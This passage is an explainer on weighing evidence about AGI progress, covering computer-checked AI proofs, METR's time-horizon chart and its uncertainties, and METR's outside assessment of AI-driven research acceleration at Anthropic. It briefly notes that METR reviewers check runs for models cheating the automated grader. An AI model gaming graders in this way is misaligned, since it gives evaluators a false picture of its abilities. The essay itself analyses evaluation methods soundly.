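In 2023, Sébastien Bubeck and colleagues at Microsoft, then OpenAI's largest investor, published *Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence*. They had early access to GPT-4 and gave it tasks they had invented, such as writing code that draws a unicorn. They published many of the prompts and answers, so readers could see that the model had done some surprising things. But OpenAI trained GPT-4 further before releasing it to the public, so outsiders could not rerun the tests on the same model to find out how often it failed or whether a small change in wording would have spoiled the result.

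The second case was about whether a result was new. The Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős left behind hundreds of open problems, and Thomas Bloom keeps a website that tracks them. In October 2025, OpenAI staff posted that GPT-5 had found solutions to several of these problems, and one executive, Kevin Weil, described them as previously unsolved. Bloom replied that "open" on his site meant only that he personally didn't know of a solution. GPT-5 had found the solutions in papers other people had already published.

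Finding correct solutions in obscure papers was useful, but it wasn't evidence that the model could do new mathematics. Quanta Magazine (2026) reports that 111 problems on the site changed from "open" to "solved" between January 2024 and August 2025, and that some of those solutions were years old. Anyone who had checked how the list worked would have known to search the literature before announcing a discovery.

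### Proofs that a computer has checked

The mathematical results of 2026 are much stronger evidence, largely because outsiders can check them without trusting the company. Many come with a version in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a proof.

Alpöge's proof of the Riemann hypothesis was 17 million lines of Lean, far more than anyone could read. Singal (2026) reports in *The Strange, Dark Tale Of The Woman Who “Debunked” The Claude-Alpöge Riemann Proof* that other people ran the code on their own machines, which took hours. The next day, the organisations behind Lean and its main library of proved results declared "full confidence" that the proof was correct. thezvi reports that Anthropic has since used Claude to shorten the proof to 76,000 lines.

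On the day of the announcement, a woman who describes herself as a physics graduate student said she had found a potentially fatal flaw in the proof. Her posts spread among people who think AI progress is mostly hype. A reader who can't follow the mathematics can still compare how each side's claim can be checked. Anyone with a computer and enough patience can rerun the Lean code, while accepting the alleged flaw meant trusting one person's word over that of the people who maintain the checker.

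OpenAI's AI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis in October. The hypothesis was, roughly, that any method for solving a basic logic problem called 3-SAT must take exponentially longer as the problem grows. The computer scientist Lance Fortnow writes in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) that the result came with a Lean proof, and that researchers posted simpler proofs within days. Anthropic published its own refutation, so the result doesn't depend on one company's work.

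Lean checks that a proof establishes the statement in the code, but somebody still has to check that the statement matches the problem mathematicians care about. Tom's Guide's *AI agents reportedly solved more than 2,600 math problems in a weekend* describes Left to Solve, a website where volunteers run their AI agents on open problems. Its records include valid proofs of statements that someone had translated into Lean incorrectly. Many of its other solved problems come from an encyclopedia of number sequences and were never famous.

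Checking a theorem's statement is usually much easier than checking its proof. On October 6, OpenAI released hundreds of results, including a 199-page proof that there are no zeros in part of the region covered by the Riemann hypothesis. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) points out that the Lean statement of this result is nine lines long and uses the library's standard definition, which leaves little room for tricks. A specialist can check those nine lines and use the computer to check the proof.

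Most of that release lacked this protection. It covered 372 problems, and OpenAI said it had fully solved 63% of them and solved special cases of another 27%. *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing maths problems* (Hindustan Times, 2026) counted 127 with checking code, while Leech and colleagues reported complete Lean proofs for 42%, or about 156. OpenAI soon withdrew three papers, and *New Math from OpenAI* (thezvi, 2026) notes that none of them had a Lean proof. Another 14 proofs needed repairs, which Leech and colleagues consider normal for work at the frontier of mathematics.

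### Which system did the work

Even a correct, new proof can be used to support the wrong claim. OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof is little evidence about Astra, the model that Brockman and Huang linked to AGI, because a different model found the argument and Astra only formalised and verified it.

Credit between people and companies can be unclear too. Mint's *OpenAI vs Mathematicians* reports that Tristan Buckmaster of New York University had been working on the same problem with Alpöge, using AI models from OpenAI and Anthropic. Buckmaster said OpenAI's effort had built on their work before they made it public. If so, the proof is weaker evidence of what the model could have done alone, though it is no less correct.

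The exact problem a model solved also matters. Alberto (2026), in *Millennium Pastimes*, specifies that OpenAI's model solved the forced version of Navier–Stokes, in which an outside force acts on the fluid. Journalists tend to omit such details, so readers can't tell which version the model solved.

### How many problems AI has solved

A list of successes is hard to interpret without the number of attempts. When OpenAI announced ten mathematical results around the start of August, the programmer and blogger Willison (2026) noticed that it hadn't said how many other problems it had spent money on without solving. In October, OpenAI said the model had tried about 4,000 problems, so its 372 results represent a success rate of about 9%. The effort per problem was modest, since each solution took an average of about three hours of computing and most of the work used the same prompt. But Hindustan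 Times notes that OpenAI released no data on which problems the model failed to solve, so outsiders can't look for a pattern in its failures.

A count from December doesn't depend on any company's choice of problems. *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, a LessWrong post by djbinder (2026), ranked open problems by how often papers mention them, then counted how many had been resolved. Mathematicians had resolved 32 of the 100 most-discussed problems in the previous six months, with AI doing much of the work. That was more than from 1992 to 2025 combined, and the earlier record for a single year was four. Unsolved problems stay on the list, so unreported failures can't inflate the result.

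The share of important problems that AI has solved depends on how importance is measured. Leech and colleagues report that OpenAI's October release included apparent proofs for 90 of the problems in ProofAtlas' *Top 500 Open Math Problems* (2026). ProofAtlas ranks problems by having language models compare them in pairs, and warns that the result is not an expert consensus. Counting mentions in papers relies on what mathematicians have chosen to write about, although it favours old problems with memorable names. Famous problems also attract the most effort from AI companies. The 32% is therefore a poor estimate of AI's chance of solving an arbitrary open problem, though it is a good measure of how quickly AI has changed mathematics.

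"Resolved" also covers anything from a proof that a model found alone to one in which it helped a person with a key step. Epoch AI applies a stricter standard to the separate list of open problems in its *FrontierMath* project, crediting AI only if the core ideas clearly came from it. Epoch AI chose problems whose solutions a purpose-built program can check, which makes the results easy to verify but excludes many questions that mathematicians care about.

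### What the proofs show about generality

Mathematics is much broader than chess, where success turned out to be a poor sign of general intelligence. OpenAI's October results came from most areas of mathematics, and only 78 of the 372 were counterexamples, single cases that show a general statement to be false. djbinder found that counterexamples also made up about a fifth of AI results on the 300 most-discussed problems, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade. The models are therefore doing more than searching for counterexamples. They are also doing more than repeating what they have read, which was a reasonable explanation of the Erdős episode but can't explain a proof that nobody had written before.

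A computer can check whether an answer is right in mathematics, but not in most other work. A developer can have a model attempt thousands of proofs, mark each one automatically, and train the model on the successes. Nobody can mark a business negotiation or a history lesson that way. AI could therefore keep improving very quickly at mathematics while improving more slowly at tasks where success is harder to recognise.

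Some evidence of this unevenness already exists. thezvi describes GPT-6.2 Astra as able to solve extremely hard problems but poor at working out what its user wanted. This is one reviewer's summary of mostly negative feedback, so it is weaker evidence than a controlled test, but it is consistent with the results of Humanity's First Exam.

Twenty-five of the world's leading mathematicians also doubt that solving problems is the right measure of mathematical ability. In the open letter that Mint quotes, they call it "only a tool and proxy" for understanding. They are mainly concerned about what AI companies are doing to mathematics, but their letter also raises the question of whether AI can develop new concepts as well as answer existing questions. The evidence on that is mixed. Leech and colleagues report that the paper on the Riemann zeros introduced a new technique but described its contribution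 as making two existing methods work together. The mathematician Frank Calegari said nobody had imagined proving the result without also proving the full Riemann hypothesis.

The best evidence about generality would come from giving the same model many other kinds of work. A proof would be much stronger evidence of AGI if it came from a model that is also good at law, planning and customer service than if it came from a program that does only mathematics. OpenAI had not released the model behind its October results when it announced them, so outsiders could check its proofs but could not find out what else it could do.

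## Testing a trend line

Test scores and proofs show what AI could do on a particular date. To argue that AGI is near, people usually join many such results into a trend line and extend it into the future, most often using METR's chart of time horizons. METR has only about 30 staff, but *How do you measure an AI boom?* in The Indian Express reports that AI researchers and Wall Street investors search its chart for signs that progress is speeding up or tapering off. The article also repeats a half-serious claim that the chart is holding up the global stock market.

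### How METR makes the chart

METR first pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, to complete a set of tasks as quickly as they can. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a task's length as the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts, which gives less weight to one very slow person than an ordinary average would. Where METR has no reliable times, it uses estimates.

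It then gives each model six attempts at every task. Software grades the results, and reviewers check for runs in which the model cheated the grader. Next, METR fits a curve that relates the model's chance of success to the length of the task:

success rate = 1 / (1 + (task length / *h*)^β)

Here *h* is the task length at which the model succeeds half the time, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. Setting the success rate to 80% gives an 80% horizon of *h* × (1/4)^(1/β), which is the rule in a technical note by METR (2026).

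The forum thread *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) gives METR's time horizons for GPT-5 as 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% success and 25 minutes at 80%. These imply a β of about 0.8. With that β, the curve predicts that GPT-5 would succeed at 89% of ten-minute tasks and 26% of eight-hour ones.

These hours measure how long the tasks take people. A model that succeeds usually finishes several times faster than a person, so a two-hour horizon doesn't mean that it can work alone for two hours. On tasks of about that length, GPT-5 always succeeded at a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest, so the horizon doesn't mean a 50% chance of success on every two-hour task either.

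Finally, METR plots the horizons of leading models against their release dates, using a scale where each step up multiplies the horizon by the same amount. The points lie close to a straight line, and its slope gives the doubling time.

### The estimates and their error ranges

The newsletter Understanding AI gives horizons of about 30 seconds for GPT-3.5 and 4 minutes for GPT-4. Kwa and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, put OpenAI's o3 at around 110 minutes. They found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and possibly faster since 2024.

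In January 2026, METR (2026) expanded the set from 170 tasks to 228 and raised the number that take people eight hours or more from 14 to 31. The table shows how the estimates changed, with confidence intervals in brackets where METR gives them.

| | Original tasks | Revised tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Doubling time since 2019 | 196 days (162 to 223) | 196 days |
| Doubling time since 2023 | 165 days (129 to 211) | 131 days (107 to 161) |
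| Doubling time since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |
| GPT-5, 50% horizon | 138 minutes (68 to 281) | 214 minutes (117 to 480) |
| Claude Opus 4.5, 50% horizon | 289 minutes (110 to 1,268) | 320 minutes (170 to 729) |

GPT-5 was the same model in both columns. Its horizon rose by 55% mostly because METR changed the tasks. The horizons of two early versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, so the recent part of the line became steeper. The trend since 2019 hardly changed, partly because METR reused its old estimates for the earliest models.

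The ranges get wider for the best models. According to *Understanding AI*, Claude Opus 4.6 has a 50% horizon of about 12 hours, with an interval from 5 to 66 hours. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

This happens because METR needs plenty of tasks on both sides of the point where a model's success rate drops to 50% to locate that point. According to Todd, the longest task in the set takes about 30 hours. If a model solves nearly everything, the estimate depends on a few long tasks, and if it solved everything, the curve would never reach 50%. METR had timed people on only five of its 31 long tasks and estimated the times for the rest. METR's *Progress Report* (2026), which covers the winter, already called the expanded set "nearly saturated".

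A few hard tasks can also distort estimates of shorter horizons. The forum post *How to game the METR plot* looks at Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which had an estimated horizon of 59 minutes in 2025. Only 14 tasks took people between one and four hours. The model succeeded at about 60% of those that took one to two hours but none of those that took two to four, and those failures lowered the whole curve.

Another post, *You’re gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR*, complains that the intervals for GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet overlap, although the second model came out 15 months later and was obviously better. One of the chart's main authors answers part of this complaint in a note on its limitations (METR, 2026). Models tend to succeed and fail on the same tasks, so comparisons between them are somewhat more precise than the separate intervals suggest. The author agrees that it makes little sense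 to care whether a new model is 10% or 20% above the last one. The slope over several years is more trustworthy, because the horizon has grown from seconds to hours and a twofold error in one point barely changes the slope.

### Extending the line at 80%

People often mix success rates when they extrapolate. They extend the chart's trend in 50% horizons to a month, then talk as if companies could hand over month-long projects, which would require a higher success rate. A sounder calculation uses the same success rate throughout.

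The 80% horizon was about 4 hours in early 2026, the figure for Mythos Preview. A working month is about 167 hours:

doublings needed = log₂(167 / 4) ≈ 5.4

If the horizon doubles every four months, it will reach one month in early 2028, about 22 months after Mythos Preview came out in April 2026. If it doubles every seven months, that will take 38 months, until mid-2029.

If the true starting point were 2 hours instead of 4, the projected date would move by one doubling, or four to seven months, while the choice of doubling time moves it by 16 months. In April, Kokotajlo and colleagues chose the faster end of the range. Kokotajlo's estimate of the doubling time went from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland's went to 4.5. They said the trend had flaws but was still the best single piece of evidence for forecasting when AI will automate coding.

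The forum post *METR Time Horizons* put growth at about tenfold a year, or a doubling every 3.6 months, but expected it to slow in 2026 or 2027. It attributed the fast pace to reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success. Companies could increase spending on this training very quickly while it was a small part of their computing budgets, but not once it had become a large part.

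### Naam's comparison with work inside companies

All of the evidence above comes from test tasks. In November 2026 the writer Ramez Naam, in *The Real World vs the Graphs*, compared the trend with data on what AI does for researchers at OpenAI and Google. He found that AI succeeded 80% of the time on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after some adjustments, and on tasks of about 9 minutes at Google.

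To estimate what the benchmark would have predicted, he used the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Among models that METR had tested, a five-point increase on the index corresponded to a doubling of the 80% horizon. The resulting estimates were roughly nine hours for OpenAI, 33 times its real figure, and roughly six hours for Google, 41 times its real figure. Both sides of the comparison are estimates because METR had not measured those models itself.

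A 33-fold gap equals about five doublings. The table adds these doublings to the earlier calculation, assuming that performance on real work improves at the same rate as performance on the benchmark, so the gap stays 33-fold.

| 80% success on a month of work | Doublings from early 2026 | Doubling every 4 months | Doubling every 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR's tasks | 5.4 | 22 months (early 2028) | 38 months (mid-2029) |
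| Work like OpenAI's | 10.4 | 42 months (late 2029) | 73 months (mid-2032) |
| Work like Google's | 10.7 | 43 months (late 2029) | 75 months (mid-2032) |

So even a very large gap delays the date by less than two years if growth is fast, and by about three if it is slow. Naam himself notes that even a hundredfold difference is only seven doublings. His more serious objection is that the gap is widening. He finds that OpenAI's internal horizon at 80% success grew much more slowly from June to October than the benchmark trend predicts. If he is right, even the later dates in the table are too early.

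His article soon became part of the wider debate. In *The Frontier Is Much More Jagged Than You Think*, Hanania used it against a critic who had cited METR's chart as a reason to expect AGI very soon.

### How OpenAI got its figures

According to the appendix and charts in OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026), an AI classifier reviewed researchers' sessions with coding agents, judged whether each task had succeeded, and estimated how long a human would have taken. Nobody at OpenAI timed a person doing these tasks. OpenAI left out sessions with an uncertain outcome, and it counted anyone in its research organisation as a "researcher", including managers and people who build infrastructure.

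The November update, OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), reports that the success rate of agents working on their own rose between March and October from 23% to 46% on tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. These are averages, and success varied widely by kind of work. Agents succeeded at 79% of jobs monitoring a training run but only 25% of jobs writing code for the systems that serve models to users. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* also gives rates of 69% for communication and 43% for building research infrastructure.

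Researchers also choose what to delegate. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas de investigación* (2026) reports OpenAI's warning that some of the improvement may come from changes in what they delegate. These changes could bias the success rate upward, if people learn to avoid delegating jobs that agents do badly, or downward, if people give agents harder jobs of the same length as the agents improve.

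We can also use OpenAI's percentages to check how much the result depends on using 80%. If we fit METR's kind of curve through the two success rates for March, and another through the two for October, the 50% horizon rises from about 50 minutes to 2 hours 13 minutes. That is a doubling every five months, which is close to the benchmark trend. The 80% horizon rises only from about 13 minutes to 16, and at that rate would take a year and a half to double. These curves are crude because each is fitted to only two points, and the 80% estimates require extending them from tasks of several hours down to about a quarter of an hour. The results are consistent with Naam's claim that progress at 80% was slow, but someone who used the same data at 50% could report that progress on real work was keeping pace with the benchmark.

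The difference is probably due in part to failures that have little to do with a task's length. An ambiguous or impossible request, or a broken tool, can ruin a ten-minute job as easily as a long one. Naam raised OpenAI's figure to allow for this and says that other reasonable allowances would not change his conclusions much. The crude curve is more sensitive to the size of the allowance. Its 80% horizon would rise from 16 minutes to 26 if a tenth of the October requests were impossible, and to 44 if a fifth were.

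Google's figure is harder to assess. It comes from a similar chart that Google DeepMind published with its Gemini Argon model, and it covers only one period, so it can't show whether the gap there is growing.

### Expert hours and newcomer hours

METR had warned that its task times come from people who know nothing about the project beforehand. It advises readers to think of a two-hour task as one that a new hire or freelancer could finish in two hours. Someone who already knew the code might need much less time. Naam says the expected difference was as much as tenfold, and acknowledges that METR and the AI 2027 forecasters both knew about it.

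A full tenfold allowance would shrink the 33-fold gap to about 3.3-fold, or fewer than two doublings. Whether to make the allowance depends on the claim. For claims about when AI could replace OpenAI's own researchers, those researchers' hours are the right measure, and most of Naam's gap remains. The smaller gap is fairer for claims about when AI could do a month of work for someone new to a project.

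In *Against the METR graph*, Nathan Witkin objects that METR took its human times from a very small and biased sample of its peers. METR acknowledges that most of its testers attended one of the world's top 100 universities. In its author's note, METR notes that using top engineers would have shortened the times, while counting failed attempts as evidence that a task takes longer would have lengthened them, and using an ordinary average would have added about 25%.

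If every task time were wrong by the same proportion, the line would move up or down without changing its slope. An error limited to the long tasks would be worse. METR's Tom Cunningham has pointed out that the times for most of those tasks are estimates, so a consistent error in them could make progress in 2025 look faster or slower than it was.

### Tasks that software can grade

Witkin concludes that the benchmark provides almost no evidence about whether AI will soon replace large numbers of office workers. He quotes METR's own list of ways its tasks are artificial. Software can score all the tasks, none involves working with other agents, few require careful use of a limited resource, and a mistake has severe consequences in only a few.

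Automatic grading may also overstate the models' abilities, because developers can train them on automatically graded tasks, as they can on proofs. METR's author says that METR would have to make its tasks more realistic than the companies' own training exercises to avoid overestimating real performance. In follow-up work, METR found that agents did substantially worse when it judged their work as a whole instead of by automatic checks.

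Time horizons outside software vary widely. METR found a horizon in mathematics similar to the one in software, but one 40 to 100 times shorter for using a computer by looking at the screen. The author puts Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for real-world coffee making at about two minutes. On another benchmark, of programming jobs with prices attached, OpenAI found no link between a job's price and a model's chance of success. More expensive jobs ought to take longer, so the author can't explain this result.

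*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's update of November 20, responds to some of these complaints. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the update adds much longer and more open-ended tasks, and that some abilities are still improving exponentially. But when METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff judged none of the designs useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These results support Witkin's criticism of the old tasks, but not his claim that the benchmark is almost uninformative, because progress on the parts of AI research that can be graded could still speed up the rest.

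Epoch AI found a similar gap when it gave six models real tasks from its office (Hong, 2026, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*). None met its standard for an employee, not even the two with the highest scores on its capabilities index.

Reliability is a separate problem. Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, calls 50% reliability a low bar and says there are no data at 95% or 99%. METR's author agrees that some jobs aren't worth automating below about 98%, but measuring a 99% horizon would require roughly 300 very different tasks at each length, with hardly any faulty ones. METR expects the trend at higher reliability to look similar because its 50% and 80% trends do. That similarity is weaker support than it sounds, because METR gets both horizons from one two-parameter curve, so they aren't fully independent. Better results on hard tasks can even lower the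 80% figure.

### Exponential, or faster

Kwa and colleagues found that steady doubling fitted the data from 2019 to March 2025 much better than a straight line or a hyperbola, a curve that rises to infinity at a definite date. METR also rejects an S-shaped curve for now, because it has seen no sign of slowing. Without such a sign, tiny changes in the data would greatly change the estimated ceiling.

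Some people expect each doubling to take less time than the last. They argue that a worker who can plan and correct mistakes over several weeks already has most of the skills needed for several months. One good reply, from a commenter on Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, is that junior programmers who can deliver a big feature in a few weeks don't automatically become able to plan and lead a project that takes years.

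*Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)* makes a different case for faster growth. It argues that requiring the same success rate at every task length understates progress, and that the fair comparison is with how people do on the same tasks. It concludes that growth measured this way is probably hyperbolic, but doesn't claim that the human data are good enough to predict a date.

Two predictions can already be checked against new data. AI 2027's faster-than-exponential curve had the 80% horizon reaching 4 hours at the end of 2025. When GPT-5 came out with an 80% horizon of 25 minutes, a commenter in tdo's thread called it strong evidence against that curve and didn't expect the horizon to reach 4 hours in time. The commenter was right about the deadline, but Mythos Preview reached 4 hours only a few months after it.

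Before METR published its result for Mythos, Todd called the 80% horizon a key thing to watch. He expected about 6 hours, based on Mythos's score on Anthropic's internal index, which he said would be six months of progress in two. METR measured 4 hours, less than he expected but still far above the roughly 1 hour for Opus 4.6. One noisy measurement isn't enough to tell whether the trend has changed.

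### Whether a long enough horizon would be AGI

People began using the chart to predict when AGI would arrive as soon as it appeared. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* argued in 2025 that the study said little about AGI and was, if anything, evidence against the most aggressive forecasts. Another post from that time, *Reactions to METR task length paper are insane*, attacked people who used the chart to justify predictions of AGI before 2030. Its author has since added a note saying "It looks like I was wrong!"

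The chart doesn't mark any task length as AGI, so anyone who reads a date from it has to choose one. Kokotajlo cut his requirement for an automated coder from an 80% horizon of three years to one year because Opus 4.6 impressed him, and neither figure comes from METR's data. With a four-month doubling time, that change alone brings the milestone forward by more than six months.

METR's author thinks there is a good argument that AGI would have an infinite horizon, since a system as capable as people could keep working on a project of any length. If so, no finite horizon is enough for AGI, and the trend line must eventually bend upwards or stop being useful. It is also unclear whether a three-year horizon would mean replacing a person who gets regular feedback from a manager or doing the whole job alone. METR's tasks involve no conversation with a person, so results on them can't show which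 meaning is right.

In *General capability*, Gregory Lewis (2026) doubts that a chart can show general capability growing exponentially. One degree Celsius is the same increase in temperature anywhere on a thermometer, but there is no such unit for AI ability. Going from one-hour to two-hour tasks covers the same distance on METR's chart as going from one-month to two-month tasks, but nobody knows whether the gains in ability are equal. His objection doesn't affect forecasts about the tasks themselves. A prediction that a model will complete 80% of month-long software projects by 2028 can still be tested.

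## Weighing evidence from inside the companies

If AI is already speeding up AI research, AGI could arrive sooner than past progress suggests. Company staff know most about whether this is happening, but many of them stand to gain financially if investors believe them, and outsiders usually can't check what they report.

In 2026, Anthropic let an outside group, METR, assess AI research acceleration, meaning how much faster AI progresses because AI systems help do the research. METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* on November 5.

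### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR's staff worked on the assessment from August 12 to October 29. Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter, thezvi, reproduces METR's list of what they could see, which includes benchmark scores for unreleased models, figures on training compute, headcount, code output, staff surveys, and internal documents about research that AI had done on its own. METR also held about 15 interviews with key staff, but these excluded particularly sensitive topics. Anthropic provided most of what METR requested and withheld a few things it considered too sensitive.

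METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, but said it wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times. Chan and Huamani, in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, add that METR's team disagreed about some of this.

The public part of the case relies mainly on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. According to hugobowne's *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, the index uses item response theory, a statistical method that can put models on one scale even if they were given different tests. Anthropic's version covers about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal. To look for acceleration, analysts fit one straight line to the scores before a certain date and another to the scores after it, then compare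 the slopes. METR reports that the later slope is 1.9 times the earlier one, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. For example, the ratio would be 1.9 if the index rose 10 points a year before October 2025 and 19 points a year afterwards.

The ratio depends on the earlier slope as much as on the later one. METR acknowledges that Anthropic's growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. If the normal rate in the example was really 12 points a year, the ratio falls to about 1.6. The index also favours tasks with checkable answers, which could make progress look faster than it is, but METR says it has sometimes understated the growth in real-world effects.

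The later slope depends partly on models that outsiders can't use. Anthropic had estimated a ratio of 1.7 when it released Haiku 5.5. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that METR got a higher figure by including newer, unreleased models. The Indian Express's *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that three of these finished training between July and October. Mowshowitz concedes that someone with only the public models could reasonably have seen one jump, at Claude Mythos, and no other change in pace.

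### How much of the speed-up comes from AI

METR estimates that AI is responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration, though it is very uncertain about that number. If Anthropic's research now moves at 1.9 times its old pace, this estimate implies that AI makes it about 1.6 times as fast as it would otherwise be, not twice as fast. The increase is 0.9, and 80% of that is 0.72, so without AI the pace would be 1.18 times the old one. Dividing 1.9 by 1.18 gives about 1.6.

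The table repeats this calculation for the ends of METR's wider range, on the assumption that AI's share is 80% throughout.

| Current pace compared with the earlier period | Pace without AI | Speed with AI compared with no AI |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 times | 1.06 times | 1.2 times |
| 1.9 times | 1.18 times | 1.6 times |
| 3 times | 1.4 times | 2.1 times |

These figures are too low if Anthropic's progress would have slowed down without AI. METR had thought a large acceleration would be surprising, because research tends to get harder as people use up the easy ideas. If progress without AI would have slowed to 0.9 times its old pace, AI would be speeding it up by a factor of about 2.1.

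Some sceptics think money explains more of the speed-up. Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron*, by a writer who works at OpenAI, mentions doubts from David Holtz of OpenAI and Seb Krier of Google DeepMind, both speaking for themselves. The sceptics objected that the public report lacked empirical rigour, largely because of Anthropic's redactions. They also objected that spending on computing power seemed to be driving the company's progress and was growing even faster than that progress.

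METR says it is confident that the acceleration did not come from faster growth in training compute. This answers part of the objection, because a company that doubles its training compute every year can explain steady progress that way, but not why progress sped up. It doesn't account for what companies spend on experiments, data and staff, though, and METR thinks that causes other than AI probably played a large role in late 2025. An outsider can't tell how much each cause contributed without the figures that Anthropic removed.

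Anthropic's staff told METR that AI speeds up research mainly by assisting people and has made few fully autonomous contributions so far, though METR saw signs that these would soon play a larger role. *Iron Makes Iron* similarly distinguishes a technology that helps to produce better versions of itself from an AI system that controls the development of its successors. People have long used iron tools to make better iron tools. So METR's finding is good evidence that current AI is useful to researchers, which could bring AGI closer, but it isn't evidence that AI can already replace them.

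METR also saw no sign of a significant bottleneck that would stop progress over the next 12 months. It isn't confident about this, because its view of the possible bottlenecks changed several times as it received more detailed information. A forecast that the doubled pace will continue into 2027 depends on this finding more than any other, but Anthropic redacted the analysis behind it.

The finding is compatible with Ramez Naam's evidence that AI does much worse on real work at OpenAI and Google than on benchmarks. METR's estimate covers well-specified tasks, and a company could double its pace on those while improving slowly on messy work. Outsiders can't repeat Naam's comparison for Anthropic because, as he complains, the company hasn't published data as detailed as OpenAI's.

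### What Anthropic removed

METR gave Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information. METR kept the right to publish its overall conclusions and to disclose whether they depended on anything Anthropic had removed. The conclusions did depend on removed material, which included most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

METR writes in its summary, reprinted in German in uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, that the public has to rely on METR's judgement far more than would be ideal. Part of the problem is that much of the hidden evidence has several plausible interpretations. Researchers at both METR and Anthropic are very unsure how to combine it into one picture. Another team might have read the same documents and settled on 1.4 or 2.5, and readers of the public version can't tell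 how likely that is.

Mowshowitz reads METR as hinting that the hidden case is stronger than the public one. He may be right, since METR says the missing evidence was the most informative. But informative evidence can still be ambiguous, so the missing pages might not settle the question.

Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who leads much of its safety work, defended the redactions in a statement that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces. He accepted that they make METR's work harder to check. But he said that revealing exactly what drives the speed-up would give away commercially sensitive information and risk "handing out a roadmap for others to go faster", which would worsen the dangers METR worries about. He called it a trade-off and said Anthropic was still weighing it.

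This is a reasonable defence if the evidence is as good as METR thinks. But a company with weak evidence could offer the same defence, so we can infer almost nothing from it about how strong the evidence is. The conclusion is more credible because METR's staff saw the material and changed their minds. According to thezvi, METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration, and the outside researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

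Outsiders could check the work without Anthropic publishing its methods. A second group could examine the same material under the same confidentiality rules and make its own estimate before seeing METR's. Mowshowitz supports the journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that Congress subpoena Anthropic. Either step would help show whether the conclusion depends on who reads the evidence.

A newer arrangement gives METR more freedom. In October, Anthropic gave six METR employees company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as its own risk staff, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. The METR employees can publish assessments without prior approval. Anthropic can still redact information such as customer data and certain details of model architecture, but this is much narrower than "any non-public information".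 McCandlish says the November assessment began well before this arrangement and is separate from it.

Mowshowitz changed his mind only slightly after reading METR's report, and was surprised that it surprised so many people. Anthropic had said about six weeks earlier, when it released Opus 5.5, that AI was speeding up its progress by at least 1.5 times, and insiders had long said that what they could see made them expect AGI soon. The report contained little news for readers who had believed these claims. But confirmation from an outside group was a good reason to reconsider for anyone who had discounted them because of the insiders' motives, and several forecasters did bring their predicted dates forward.

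### Anthropic's own risk reports

Anthropic publishes reports on the dangers of its models, and METR has reviewed several of them. In the February 2026 report, Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research. The argument relied partly on a survey of staff who used the model. METR criticised the survey's small sample, framing and coarse answer options, and noticed that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no".

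METR still agreed with Anthropic's conclusion, because later evidence, including its own tests, showed that the model couldn't do research on its own in key areas. METR said it would probably have disagreed with only the evidence in the report.

Anthropic published its next report in August. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reports that Anthropic said AI had significantly sped up its research, but had not yet doubled its speed. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that the company still rated the risk from automated research "low", but with noticeably less conviction than before. Its best tests of the relevant abilities were saturated, so the company could no longer use them to rule much out.

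METR compared the public report with a private version and other internal data, and concluded that the public one "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", as quoted in KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. The report could leave readers with too low an estimate even if Anthropic's statement about "twice as fast" was true. Anthropic was comparing its research with what it would be without AI, and METR's central figures for October imply about 1.6 times on that measure, which is less than double.

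This should surprise anyone who thinks AI companies always exaggerate. A company that wants to impress investors has a reason to overstate its progress, but a risk report is meant to show that the company has the danger under control, and faster progress makes that harder to show. So the likely direction of any bias depends on the document. The company could also have made an honest mistake, since METR's own view of the evidence kept changing during the assessment.

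### Staff estimates of their own productivity

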